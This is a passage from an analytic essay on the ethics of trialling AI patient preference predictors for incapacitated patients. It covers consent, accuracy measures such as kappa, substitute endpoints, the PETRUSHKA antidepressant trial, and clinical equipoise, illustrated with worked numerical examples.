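In these studies, clinicians sometimes had more say than patients about taking part. In the successor trial, four of the 167 eligible clinicians declined to take part, while patients could withdraw only after randomisation, as eight did. In *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, an Indiana pilot of mortality alerts, the hospital doctors gave verbal consent and the board waived the requirement for informed consent. This may be acceptable when patients can still answer for themselves, but it is not a precedent for the ventilator trial, where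 they cannot.

### Consent to values that nobody can state

If the ventilator researchers did seek delegation consent in advance from healthy volunteers, their form could describe the software's data, role and error rate. But anyone who delegates a life-or-death decision also needs to know how the software or person deciding will weigh what matters, such as how much dependence to treat as worse than death. If the software is built on a language model, its makers may be unable to explain this. In Basu's pilot, the models' responses acknowledged what patients wanted, but the advice barely changed. On this argument, the volunteers' consent could not be informed, because nobody could describe to them what they were authorising.

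The reply is that people already accept human surrogates without being able to spell out how those surrogates decide. Ruth could not have written down how her son weighs dependence against death, and he probably could not either. Most people have not even chosen their surrogate, because the law supplies one. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, argues that neither a relative nor a program can provide autonomy if that means forming and expressing one's own decision, but that a program might help if it means getting a decision that fits one's preferences.

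The reply is right that we can't demand a complete statement of values, since no surrogate could provide one. But a human surrogate still differs from software. Ruth has watched her son make decisions for forty years, and she could have told him what she wanted and asked what he would do. Doctors can question his reasons, and if he judges badly, he does so for only one patient. People who never name a surrogate can also expect the hospital to turn to their family. They have no similar reason to expect the hospital to consult software, so their silence is weak evidence that they accept its use.

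Volunteers don't know the software as they know their relatives, but a record of its past decisions could partly make up for this. They could see what it predicted for a hundred other people, or test it on questions about their own care to see where it goes wrong. They would then know roughly how it tends to decide, which is about what people know of their relatives, who don't reveal the exact weights behind each decision either. For unconscious patients, though, the record is useful only if someone can tell which predictions were right.

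## What a trial can count as the right decision

In a trial of a diagnostic test, researchers compare each result with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth. The trial of the eye-screening software had one, but the ventilator trial does not, because no scan or later event can confirm its software's estimate of what Ruth would have wanted.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 review by Brian Earp and other supporters of preference predictors, gives four reasons why nobody can fully check such an estimate:

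1. There may be no record of what the patient wanted.
2. Nobody can ask the patient now.
3. If the patient dies or never regains capacity, nobody can ask later.
4. A patient who recovers may give a different answer from the one they would have given before, because serious illness can change people.

Earp and his co-authors point out that the same reasons apply to a relative's judgment. The difficulty comes from the patient's incapacity, so using a person instead of software does not remove it.

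Researchers can check many delegated decisions by asking the person what they want. Before software renews a patient's cholesterol drug, a researcher could ask the patient and compare her answer with the software's decision, though her answer might be different next week. Preference predictors for unconscious patients are harder to check because researchers can't ask the patients. Researchers have been working on these predictors for nearly twenty years.

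### How far the predictors have got

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If nobody knew his wishes, a doctor would enter his characteristics and circumstances into a computer, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate how likely he was to want antibiotics.

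Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed this in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they suggested large surveys of people's backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and of the treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first such predictor built with machine learning. Its makers used the answers of 1,811 people in a Swiss survey on ageing and tested the predictor on people from the same survey, not on hospital patients.

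Critics of the 2014 proposal objected that a prediction based on other people's answers would not respect the patient as an individual. Earp and colleagues responded in January 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposed P4, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material by or about the patient. When they wrote the 2026 review, they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. Earp told Kusterbeck that P4 was "still mostly theoretical".

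Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 in Singapore have tried a related system, ACPAgent, described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers put each person's answers into the model's instructions instead of retraining it. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes plans to extend the work into a "patient co-pilot", which is at the proof-of-concept stage.

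Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a research fellow at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, also studies how AI can help determine which patients with life-threatening conditions will survive, according to UW Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life*. Researchers can check these predictions against whether the patients survive, although a pessimistic prediction can come true because doctors act on it. A system like this could supply the 30% chance of survival in the example of Ruth and Daniel, but not the values of 0.8 and 0.2 that they place on surviving with a severe disability.

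The ventilator trial would therefore go well beyond the published tests of these predictors, none of which involved patients who had lost the ability to decide.

### How often relatives and software are right

The usual test relies on people who can still answer for themselves. Researchers describe a scenario, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask which treatments the person would want. Separately, they ask a relative to predict the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues' *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those whom the patients had chosen themselves did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

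Later work gives similar figures. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, the median agreement was 71%, and half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. One of those studies, from 1994, found surrogates more accurate after a prior discussion. But *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites research suggesting that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Surrogates' own values may contribute to the disagreement. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia seem to affect what they recommend.

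The Swiss predictor correctly predicted up to 70.6% of the time whether people would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, and it was more accurate than their partners.

ACPAgent's published score of 86.7% is higher than the rate at which its recommendations matched participants' own choices, which was 75%. In each of five scenarios about resuscitation, participants chose for themselves before they saw the system's recommendation. They then said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, which is the 86.7% that NUS Medicine quotes. In nine of those 65 cases, the system had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, so the recommendation matched the original choice in 56 cases.

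*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports a test of whether GPT-4 could predict people's choices between two donor kidneys. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one of a person's other choices and 80% after seeing five. The 605 people were synthetic, and the researchers generated their choices from a statistical model of real patients' answers. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 can find patterns produced by a formula, but weaker evidence that it can predict what a real patient would choose.

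### When one answer for everyone scores well

Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A program that answered "refuse" for all of them, using no information about the individual patient, would be right 75% of the time, better than the surrogates' average accuracy of 68%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, if the predictions and the patients' wishes had the same totals but no connection:

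κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the program that always prints "refuse", the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 1 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.75. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Now take an invented predictor that does use information about each patient:

| | Patient would refuse | Patient would accept | Total |
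|---|---|---|---|
| Software predicts refusal | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Software predicts acceptance | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

This program is right in 80 of 100 cases. The agreement expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. The program is only five percentage points more accurate than the one that always gives the same answer, but it identifies 15 of the 25 people who want treatment, while the other identifies none.

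Relatives can have the same problem. A separate study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. In the scenario where the alternative was no treatment, surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' answers. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.18, and surrogates predicted only one of the five refusals.

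The table below makes the same comparison for two of the predictors. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% of people in the Swiss survey wanted resuscitation, while *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports 65.2% for the same survey after weighting. The kappa for the Swiss predictor is an estimate that assumes it predicted "yes" as often as people said "yes". The kappa for ACPAgent comes from the study's list of choices.

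| Who predicted | Decision | Correct | Score for always giving the commonest answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Clot drug after a stroke | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Swiss predictor | Resuscitation | Up to 70.6% | 59–65% | About 0.35–0.39 |
| ACPAgent | Resuscitation | 75% | 57% | About 0.50 |

ACPAgent's lead is uncertain because the 75 choices came from only 15 people. Some of its agreement with them also comes from the scenarios themselves. Participants mostly wanted resuscitation when the illness was treatable and mostly refused it when they had weeks to live, so a system could score well using only the prognosis.

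Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that did little more than that. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Where a scenario gave no figures, the rule depended on whether the description sounded hopeful. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. But within any one scenario the rule gives everyone the same answer, including Ruth and Daniel, so its kappa there is zero. If a trial compared software only with relatives, researchers could therefore conclude that the software predicts what individuals want when it only predicts what most people want.

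Language models may be especially prone to this. The review quotes the critics Starke and Jox, who worry that even a model trained on a patient's own writings could fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Calculating kappa separately for each scenario would reveal this failure, which overall accuracy might hide.

Kappa has weaknesses too. When nearly everyone wants the same thing, its value depends on a handful of people, such as the five who refused the clot drug. It also counts all errors equally. In the invented example, the software wrongly predicts refusal for 10 of the 25 people who want treatment and acceptance for 10 of the 75 who do not. If doctors followed these predictions, the first 10 people would die and the other 10 would survive against their wishes. A board may not consider these errors equally bad, so it should ask for both error rates as well as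 kappa.

### When people do not repeat their own answers

Even the people whose wishes researchers want to predict do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose each person has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability *q* each time. Two answers will match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

retest agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If 80% of people give the same answer on two occasions, then *q*, the chance that a person gives their usual answer on a given day, is (1 + √0.6) / 2, or about 0.89. Even a perfect predictor that always named a person's usual answer would match what people said on a given day only about 89% of the time.

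This calculation assumes that everyone is equally consistent, that the two answers are independent of each other, and that nobody's usual answer changes in between. If some people are more consistent than others, the ceiling is lower. For example, if 60% of people always gave their usual answer and 40% answered at random, retest agreement would again be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but the best possible predictor would score only 0.80. If people remember and repeat their first answer, retest agreement will look too high, and so will the ceiling. Real changes of mind lower retest agreement and make the ceiling look too low, because a predictor with recent information could keep up with them.

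Patients' inconsistency also limits how accurate surrogates can be. Some of the 32% of answers they got wrong in the 2006 review may reflect this inconsistency rather than the surrogates' ignorance.

The retest problem also affects a result that supporters of P4 often find encouraging. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people about their lives, then had language models answer a social survey as each of them. The 2026 review gives the models' accuracy as about 85%, but explains elsewhere that this is 85% of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If participants had repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have matched 68%. The survey was mostly about social attitudes, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%. Nor does the result show that a predictor could get 85% of treatment choices right.

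### Which answer the software should predict

Developers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. A team that hoped to build a resuscitation predictor at a university hospital soon met this problem, one of its members recalls on a BMJ blog. The question was whether to train the software to predict the instruction in a patient's record or the one the patient would have wanted.

The orders in patients' records can differ greatly from the patients' own preferences. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the two agreed only 30.2% of the time. Software trained on the orders would learn what hospitals do, which may not be what patients want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate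 orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those orders could predict that a patient wants to be resuscitated when the lack of an order actually reflects distrust of hospitals.

Asking people directly avoids this, but their answers may rest on factual mistakes. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive to discharge after resuscitation. People who knew this were about 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation. Software that perfectly predicted everyone's stated wishes would reproduce these mistakes.

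Earp and his co-authors therefore agree with another critic, Schwan, that P4 should look for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. They do not want it to predict every choice a patient would make. Their example is a patient who would refuse intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles.

This is sensible for the needle case, but it makes the software harder to test. If the software predicts acceptance and the person says no, the developers can claim that it identified the person's deeper values and that the refusal came from fear. They could explain away almost any error this way. A protocol should state in advance whether the software is meant to predict a choice or a judgment about values. If it is meant to predict a judgment about values, the protocol should also say who will decide which refusals do not count, and they should decide without seeing the software's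 output.

### What researchers could measure instead

When a trial has no reference standard, researchers have to measure other outcomes in place of the one they care about. Four such substitute endpoints are plausible.

| Endpoint | Who can provide it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with earlier wishes | People who stated their wishes before losing capacity | The wishes may be outdated or mistaken |
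| Relatives' distress | Relatives, months later | A confident but wrong estimate may comfort them |
| Later regret | Patients who recover enough to answer | Patients who die cannot answer |
| Adherence, meaning staying on a treatment | Patients who are free to stop | People stay or stop for many reasons |

Agreement with a person's earlier wishes is the closest measure of whether a decision was right. The review suggests studying people who turn out to have been close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions from older data with what they said shortly before losing it and, where possible, after recovering. That might work for patients awaiting a risky operation, but rarely for those with sudden brain injuries, because nobody expects them.

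Relatives' distress matters in its own right. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* describes a review by Wendler and Rid of 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates, in which the emotional effects of deciding often lasted months and sometimes years. If the ventilator software eased that burden, it would benefit Ruth's sons, but that would not be evidence that they had chosen what she wanted.

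Regret is a less reliable guide than it seems, because only patients who survive can report it. Daniel could report regret if the software wrongly kept him on the ventilator and he recovered enough to speak, but Ruth could not if it wrongly led to her death. Software that favoured withdrawal in every doubtful case would leave very few patients able to regret the decision, so a trial that counted only regret might rate it highly.

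Software can also influence the participants' judgments that researchers use to assess it. In the nine ACPAgent cases where participants accepted a recommendation that contradicted their own choice, they had just read the system's reasons. Those reasons may have helped them think more clearly or merely persuaded them. Either way, researchers who want to test a prediction should record people's answers before showing them the output.

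Another test does not require a correct answer. Researchers could reverse a patient's stated values, as Basu did in his pilot, and see whether the predictor's estimate changes. If it barely changes, something is probably wrong. Passing would not show that any single estimate was right, but a board could require the test before a trial began.

### What the PETRUSHKA trial measured

Adherence was the main outcome of PETRUSHKA, a randomised trial of a tool for choosing antidepressants. Andrea Cipriani and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in April 2026. The trial enrolled 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom.

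*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that predicts how much each drug will reduce a patient's symptoms, how likely the patient is to stop taking it, and how likely it is to cause various side effects. Each of the three counts for a third of the drug's score. Patients can say which side effects they most want to avoid, and the tool divides the side-effect third accordingly. It shows the three drugs with the best scores, and the patient and clinician choose.

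Patients' values therefore affect only part of the ranking. Someone who would put up with almost any side effect to feel less depressed cannot tell the tool to give more weight to symptoms. The designers chose the weights for everyone, though they published them.

After eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the tool group had stopped taking their drug, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care. At 24 weeks, the tool group also had milder depression, averaging 7.1 on a 27-point scale against 9.2 in usual care. But the researchers had 24-week scores for only 129 people in each group, fewer than half of those enrolled, and patients knew which group they were in.

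The PETRUSHKA trial's *End of Trial Report* (2026), a summary for the public, wrongly describes patients in the tool group as "around 40% more likely to continue". Their risk of stopping was about 38% lower, but they were about 14% more likely to continue (83% did, compared with 73% in the other group).

Adherence is a reasonable outcome for this trial, since guidelines recommend trying an antidepressant for six to eight weeks and most prescriptions last less than 30 days. But adherence is only loosely related to whether patients got the drug that suited their priorities. A man who dreads weight gain may gain weight and keep taking the drug because he does not want to start again with another, and the trial would count him as a success. A woman who decides after three weeks that she would prefer therapy to pills would count as a failure, though she may have made the right decision for herself.

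The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), lists twelve main secondary outcomes, including symptoms, suicidality, quality of life and costs. None measures whether the choice matched the patient's preferences or whether the patient regretted it. The trial also cannot separate the effect of asking about preferences from the effect of deciding together. Cipriani said in ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation* that doing so would need a different design and a much larger sample.

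PETRUSHKA shows that researchers can run a randomised trial of a tool that uses patients' values and find a benefit without measuring how well the decisions fit those values. Its patients could at least have answered questions about that fit. In the ventilator trial, adherence would be a meaningless measure, because an unconscious patient stays on whatever treatment the doctors give.

### Whether a correct guess respects a choice nobody made

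Even if the software could somehow be shown to be right that Daniel would refuse the ventilator, some critics would object that he has not actually refused it. If a charity correctly predicted that a man would give it $100 and took the money from his account, he could fairly complain that nobody had asked him. On this view, respecting people means letting them decide, and acting on a prediction does not do that, even if the prediction is accurate.

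*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better software can help answer the factual question but cannot establish the moral claim. Starke and Jox go further and argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the personal reasons behind a preference, which comes from knowing the person. They still went on to help build the Swiss predictor.

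Defenders can reply that the charity could have asked the man or left his money alone. Daniel's doctors can't ask him, and they have no neutral option, because continuing the ventilator is as much a decision as withdrawing it. He has authorised neither, so what he would probably have wanted is surely relevant. The 2026 review adds that it helps to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows his reasons.

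P4 might also provide reasons. In the review's example, it cites a 1990 email in which a patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. If the email exists, it would be useful evidence, and the family could read it and judge whether he still felt that way. But a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its prediction, so the family should check the email and not rely on the explanation.

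The defenders' reply works for software that informs a family, which is how Earp and his co-authors expect hospitals to use P4. But a predicted refusal does not have the same standing as a real one. If Daniel had signed a refusal, his doctors would have to take it seriously even if they thought it unwise and out of character. A prediction that he would refuse is only evidence, which they may set aside if they find better evidence. A trial should therefore report decisions that followed a patient's recorded wishes separately from those that followed a prediction, so that it does not count both as respecting the patient's choice.

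Greater accuracy would not settle who should decide, either. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. If relatives' authority rested only on predicting well, their average accuracy of 68% would only weakly support it. But it may also rest on their place in the patient's life, and a patient might prefer a daughter's imperfect decision to a program's more accurate one.

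Two of P4's critics, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that the software could draft people's advance directives while they can still decide, so that they could approve or correct each answer. This would partly meet the objection, because an approved answer would be the person's choice rather than a guess. The corrections would also give researchers a record of the software's mistakes, provided that people read the drafts carefully.

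## Whether people may be randomised when experts disagree about values

The ventilator trial would randomly assign which patients' doctors see the software's estimate. Many ethicists allow this only under equipoise, which roughly means that experts have not settled which arm of the trial is better. For a new antibiotic, "better" means that more patients recover. For a preference predictor, it could mean that more patients get what they wanted, or that fewer families suffer over the decision. Experts who agree on every fact can still disagree about which of these matters more.

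### Where the requirement comes from

Charles Fried, a law professor, introduced the term "equipoise" into research ethics in 1974. He held that doctors owe complete loyalty to their patient's health, so a doctor may let chance pick the treatment only when personally unsure which one is better. London (2020), in *Equipoise*, explains why this rule is unworkable. Few trials could start, because a doctor who weighs everything will nearly always lean one way, and few could finish, because early results would give the doctor a preference long before they were statistically convincing. The rule would also allow pointless trials, such as a comparison of two drugs that everyone already knows to be equally good.

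In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) argued that the uncertainty needed to justify a trial is the profession's rather than the individual doctor's, and called this clinical equipoise. A doctor who is convinced that the new treatment is better may still enrol patients, as long as she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the old one. Even if the investigators tell an ethics committee that they would want the new treatment for their own families, Freedman thinks the trial is ethical, because a preference that would not convince colleagues has no special authority. It is also largely luck whether a patient sees a doctor who prefers the new treatment or one who prefers the old.

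Freedman's second condition, which people often forget, is that the trial must be designed so that, if it succeeds, its results can reasonably be expected to settle the dispute.

A trial in intensive care illustrates both conditions. Some doctors thought that a video laryngoscope, a camera for guiding a breathing tube into the windpipe, was safer than the conventional instrument, and others disagreed. London (2017) recounts in *Equipoise in Research* that the ethics committee regarded both instruments as standard care and let researchers enrol incapacitated patients even when no surrogate was present. The video laryngoscope's apparent advantages did not lead to better outcomes, and it may have caused more life-threatening complications. Both sides wanted the tube placed correctly and without injury, so the results could change minds on either side. Eye screening also has an agreed aim, which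 may be why most of the panel convened by Nichol and colleagues thought equipoise was much the same for AI as for other interventions.

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject the requirement. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), they argue that research and treatment have fundamentally different ethics, so a rule derived from a doctor's duty to treat has no place in a trial. In a later article, *Clinical equipoise and the incoherence of research ethics*, they accept that a trial should start from an honest null hypothesis, meaning that the researchers do not assume the answer. But they question the claim that no participant may receive something known to be inferior. They would instead require researchers not to exploit participants.

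London keeps equipoise but bases it on people's equal standing rather than doctors' duties, so it also covers trials run by economists or psychologists. He separates basic interests, such as being physically and mentally able to plan a life and pursue it, from personal interests, which depend on the plan someone has chosen. When illness threatens basic interests, every participant must get care that at least "a reasonable minority" of experts would consider best for that person. Participants may agree to sacrifice personal interests, so a trial could give some volunteers with mild hay fever a placebo even though good treatments exist.

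Many delegated decisions are easy to judge using London's distinction. An adult can agree to test a shopping agent that sometimes buys the wrong thing, whatever experts think of it. The ventilator trial is much harder to judge, because the patient's life is at stake and the patient cannot consent to any sacrifice.

### The dilemma

Clinical equipoise has to cover either disagreements about values or only disagreements about facts, and both answers cause trouble.

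If disagreements about values count towards equipoise, it may never end. Doctors who put the patient's wishes first may always favour the software, while those who put the family's peace of mind first may always favour leaving relatives to decide unaided. No trial result would resolve that disagreement, so researchers could justify randomising patients in one trial after another.

If equipoise depends only on uncertainty about facts, it ends once researchers know what each arm does. They must then stop randomising, even though reasonable people still disagree about which arm is better. Researchers would normally give everyone the better treatment next, but here the facts alone do not show which treatment that is.

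Freedman's second condition, that a trial can be expected to settle the experts' dispute, is too restrictive if read strictly. When the experts disagree even partly about values, no trial can be expected to settle the whole dispute, so the condition would forbid not only the endless trials but also the first one.

London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, treat protecting participants and resolving a dispute as separate requirements. They place each expert on a scale from 0 to 100% by how confident the expert is that the new treatment is better. If at least a reasonable minority of experts is on each side of 50%, nobody in the trial gets care that all the experts think is worse. Whether the trial is worth running depends on whether its results could move experts along the scale.

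Experts sometimes do not change their minds even when the question is factual. In 1970 a well-run trial strongly indicated that tolbutamide, a widely used diabetes drug, was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors were unpersuaded. Experts who differ over values could accept all the evidence from a trial and still disagree. London and his co-authors acknowledge that a single number for each expert does not show differences in how much weight experts give to effectiveness, side effects or ease of use. These differences may make up most of the dispute over a preference predictor.

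It is also unclear why experts' values should matter here. Intensive care doctors know far more than Ruth's sons about her chance of survival, but they have no special knowledge of how much a family's distress should count against a patient's wishes. Even if 95% of doctors gave the same answer, their agreement would not show that Ruth shared their view.

### A worked example

Suppose the facts are already known, and researchers could somehow check every decision against what the patient wanted. The figures are invented, except for the 68%, which is the average accuracy of relatives in the 2006 review.

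| | Decisions that match the patient's wishes | Families left in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 75% | 40% |
| Relatives alone | 68% | 30% |

Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that someone gives to matching the patient's wishes. The rest, 1 − *w*, goes to sparing the family distress. Each arm's score is:

*w* × (share of decisions that match) + (1 − *w*) × (share of families not in distress)

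This gives:

- Software: 0.75*w* + 0.60(1 − *w*) = 0.60 + 0.15*w*
- Relatives alone: 0.68*w* + 0.70(1 − *w*) = 0.70 − 0.02*w*

The software is better when 0.60 + 0.15*w* is greater than 0.70 − 0.02*w*. That means 0.17*w* > 0.10, or *w* > 0.588. Only someone who gives matching more than about 59% of the weight should prefer the software.

In every 100 cases, the software gives seven more patients the decision they wanted and leaves ten more families in distress. Anyone who prefers the software must think that one more matched decision outweighs about 1.4 more distressed families. Many people would think so when the decision is about life and death. Others would not, especially if they thought the patient cared most about the family. A trial with a million patients would make the 75% and the 40% more precise, but its results could not determine how much weight to give matched decisions relative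 to family distress.

A board can settle the weight without anyone noticing, just by following its own rules. If it ignored the families' distress because relatives are not subjects, it would in effect set *w* at 1. The software would then be clearly better, and there would no longer seem to be equipoise.

Before the trial, the facts are also uncertain. Suppose experts agree that the software will distress ten more families in every 100 but do not know *g*, the increase in the proportion of decisions it will get right. The software is better when *w* is greater than 0.10 / (0.10 + *g*).

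| Extra matched decisions per 100 | Weight on matching needed to prefer the software |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 20 | 33% |

If the plausible gains run from 2 to 20, the trial could change the mind of anyone whose weight lies between 33% and 83%. People outside that range would prefer the same arm whatever the result.

A board could therefore ease the dilemma by asking the researchers to survey doctors, former patients and families about their weights before the trial. If many answers fell between 33% and 83%, the trial would be worth running even though it would not produce a consensus. Equipoise would end once further data were unlikely to change many people's preferences, even if those preferences still differed. The survey would share the weaknesses of the standard gamble, and someone who believes that software must never take part in such decisions would object to the trial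 whatever the value of *g*.

### Four ways round the disagreement

The philosopher Arthur Schafer argued that the final choice of treatment belongs to the patient, so the patient's values can restore equipoise when the doctor has a preference. Freedman disagreed, arguing that if a competent doctor judges one treatment to be worse for a patient, considering the quality of life the patient can achieve, it is wrong to offer that treatment even if the patient would accept it.

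Freedman's reply is strong when the doctor's judgment rests on medical facts, but much weaker when that judgment rests on how the doctor ranks the outcomes. Ruth's doctor has no professional ground for calling the ventilator worse for her than comfort care. It therefore seems right to let patients who can speak define "better" by their own values. In practice, though, a patient who knows the figures and her own priorities will usually know which arm she wants, and has little reason to accept randomisation. For an unconscious patient, someone would have to guess how she weighed her wishes against her family's distress.

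Researchers could randomise only people who are indifferent between the arms, so that nobody receives an arm they think is worse. But few people may be indifferent. If weights were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and everyone within five points of the 59% threshold were willing to leave the choice to chance, one person in ten would qualify. The researchers would have to approach about 2,000 people to enrol 200. The participants would also be the people for whom the choice matters least, and their families might react differently from other families.

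The statistician Paul Meier thought most people would give up a modest expected gain to help researchers learn something valuable, and their willingness would widen the group. Freedman doubted that enough patients, particularly the very ill, would be so generous. He noted that a breast cancer trial had failed to recruit enough patients, largely because its doctors already had a preference between the treatments. In the ventilator trial, relatives would make that sacrifice on the patient's behalf.

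A trial could randomise hospitals instead of patients, so that some hospitals use the software for everyone while others carry on as before. Where a patient lives already affects her care, and no doctor would have to treat two patients differently because of a random draw. This design also stops doctors from applying what they learn from the software to patients in the comparison arm.

Randomising hospitals does not make the arms more equal, however. Someone in an ambulance cannot choose a hospital that suits her values, so she may have less say than she would if researchers asked her family about joining a trial. Randomising hospitals also takes more patients, because patients in one hospital tend to be alike, so each adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients in each hospital and ρ measures how alike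 they are. With 100 patients per hospital and ρ at 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95. A trial that needed 200 individually randomised patients would need about 1,190, in twelve hospitals.

Critics of equipoise would drop it. London counts Annette Rid and David Wendler, who formally proposed the preference predictor, among these critics. A review board could instead limit net risk, meaning how much worse off participants might be than if they had stayed out of the trial, after subtracting any benefit. The board would not have to argue about whether experts are divided. It could also allow small sacrifices for valuable knowledge, which researchers already ask for when they take an extra blood sample.

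But subtracting benefits from risks requires the same weights. Patients in the comparison arm get the care they would have had anyway, so any net risk falls on the software arm. With a weight of 70% on matching, that arm scores 0.705 against 0.686 for relatives alone, so there is no net risk. With a weight of 50%, it scores 0.675 against 0.690, so there is a net risk. The board would still have to choose a weight or find a limit acceptable across all reasonable weights. London suggests setting the limit on uncompensated risk by comparison with the risks that society lets paramedics and volunteer firefighters take, but those people agreed to take them.

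None of the four proposals removes the need to discuss weights openly. For the ventilator trial, the most defensible rule is probably to randomise patients only if reasonable weights favour different arms and the trial could change many people's preferences. London applies his test to each participant as well as to the whole protocol, and a board could do the same with values. If Ruth had often said that her sons' peace of mind mattered more to her than how she died, her weight on matching would be low. The software arm would then be worse for her on the figures above, so the researchers should leave her out of the trial.

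### Whom the software should have to beat

The choice of comparison arm can determine a trial's result before the trial starts. In the table below, only the 68% figure comes from real studies. The software matches patients' wishes 75% of the time in every row, although its real accuracy would also vary with the patient.

| Who decides in the comparison arm | Decisions that match | Difference with the software |
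|---|---|---|
| A relative who knows the patient's views well | 85% | 10 points worse |
| An average relative | 68% | 7 points better |
| Nobody who knows the patient, so doctors continue treatment by default | 40% | 35 points better |

A trial that enrolled everyone might show that the software helped on average even though it left patients with a well-informed daughter worse off. Under London's test, the researchers should not enrol patients with such a daughter if no reasonable minority of experts would recommend the software for them.

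Those daughters are hard to identify, since surrogates in the 2006 review were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them. The researchers could exclude families who have evidence beyond their own confidence, such as a letter in which the patient described what she would want. Alternatively, they could report results separately for families with and without such evidence.

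If hospitals plan to use the software for most patients, the obvious comparison is an average relative. But the two groups would probably differ in more than the use of software. Staff might explain the software's estimate to the family, and that conversation alone could improve the decision. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same amount of time with staff. In the group without the software, staff would use that time to ask the family what the patient was like.

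Patients who have nobody to speak for them could gain the most from the software. It would also look best when compared with a default that ignores their wishes, which makes that comparison tempting for developers. The result would be weak evidence about patients with families, but a hospital might still use it to justify buying the software for everyone.

That comparison also faces an ethical objection. London argues that participants are entitled to the level of care their health system could sustainably provide, which may be better than what it provides now. If a hospital could afford an independent advocate for patients without relatives, the trial should compare the software with the advocate, even if usual care there provides no one. By the same reasoning, researchers need not provide an advocate where no comparable health system could sustain one. London's example is the 2014 Ebola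 outbreak, when it would have made no sense to require a treatment designed for West Africa to match the best American intensive care.

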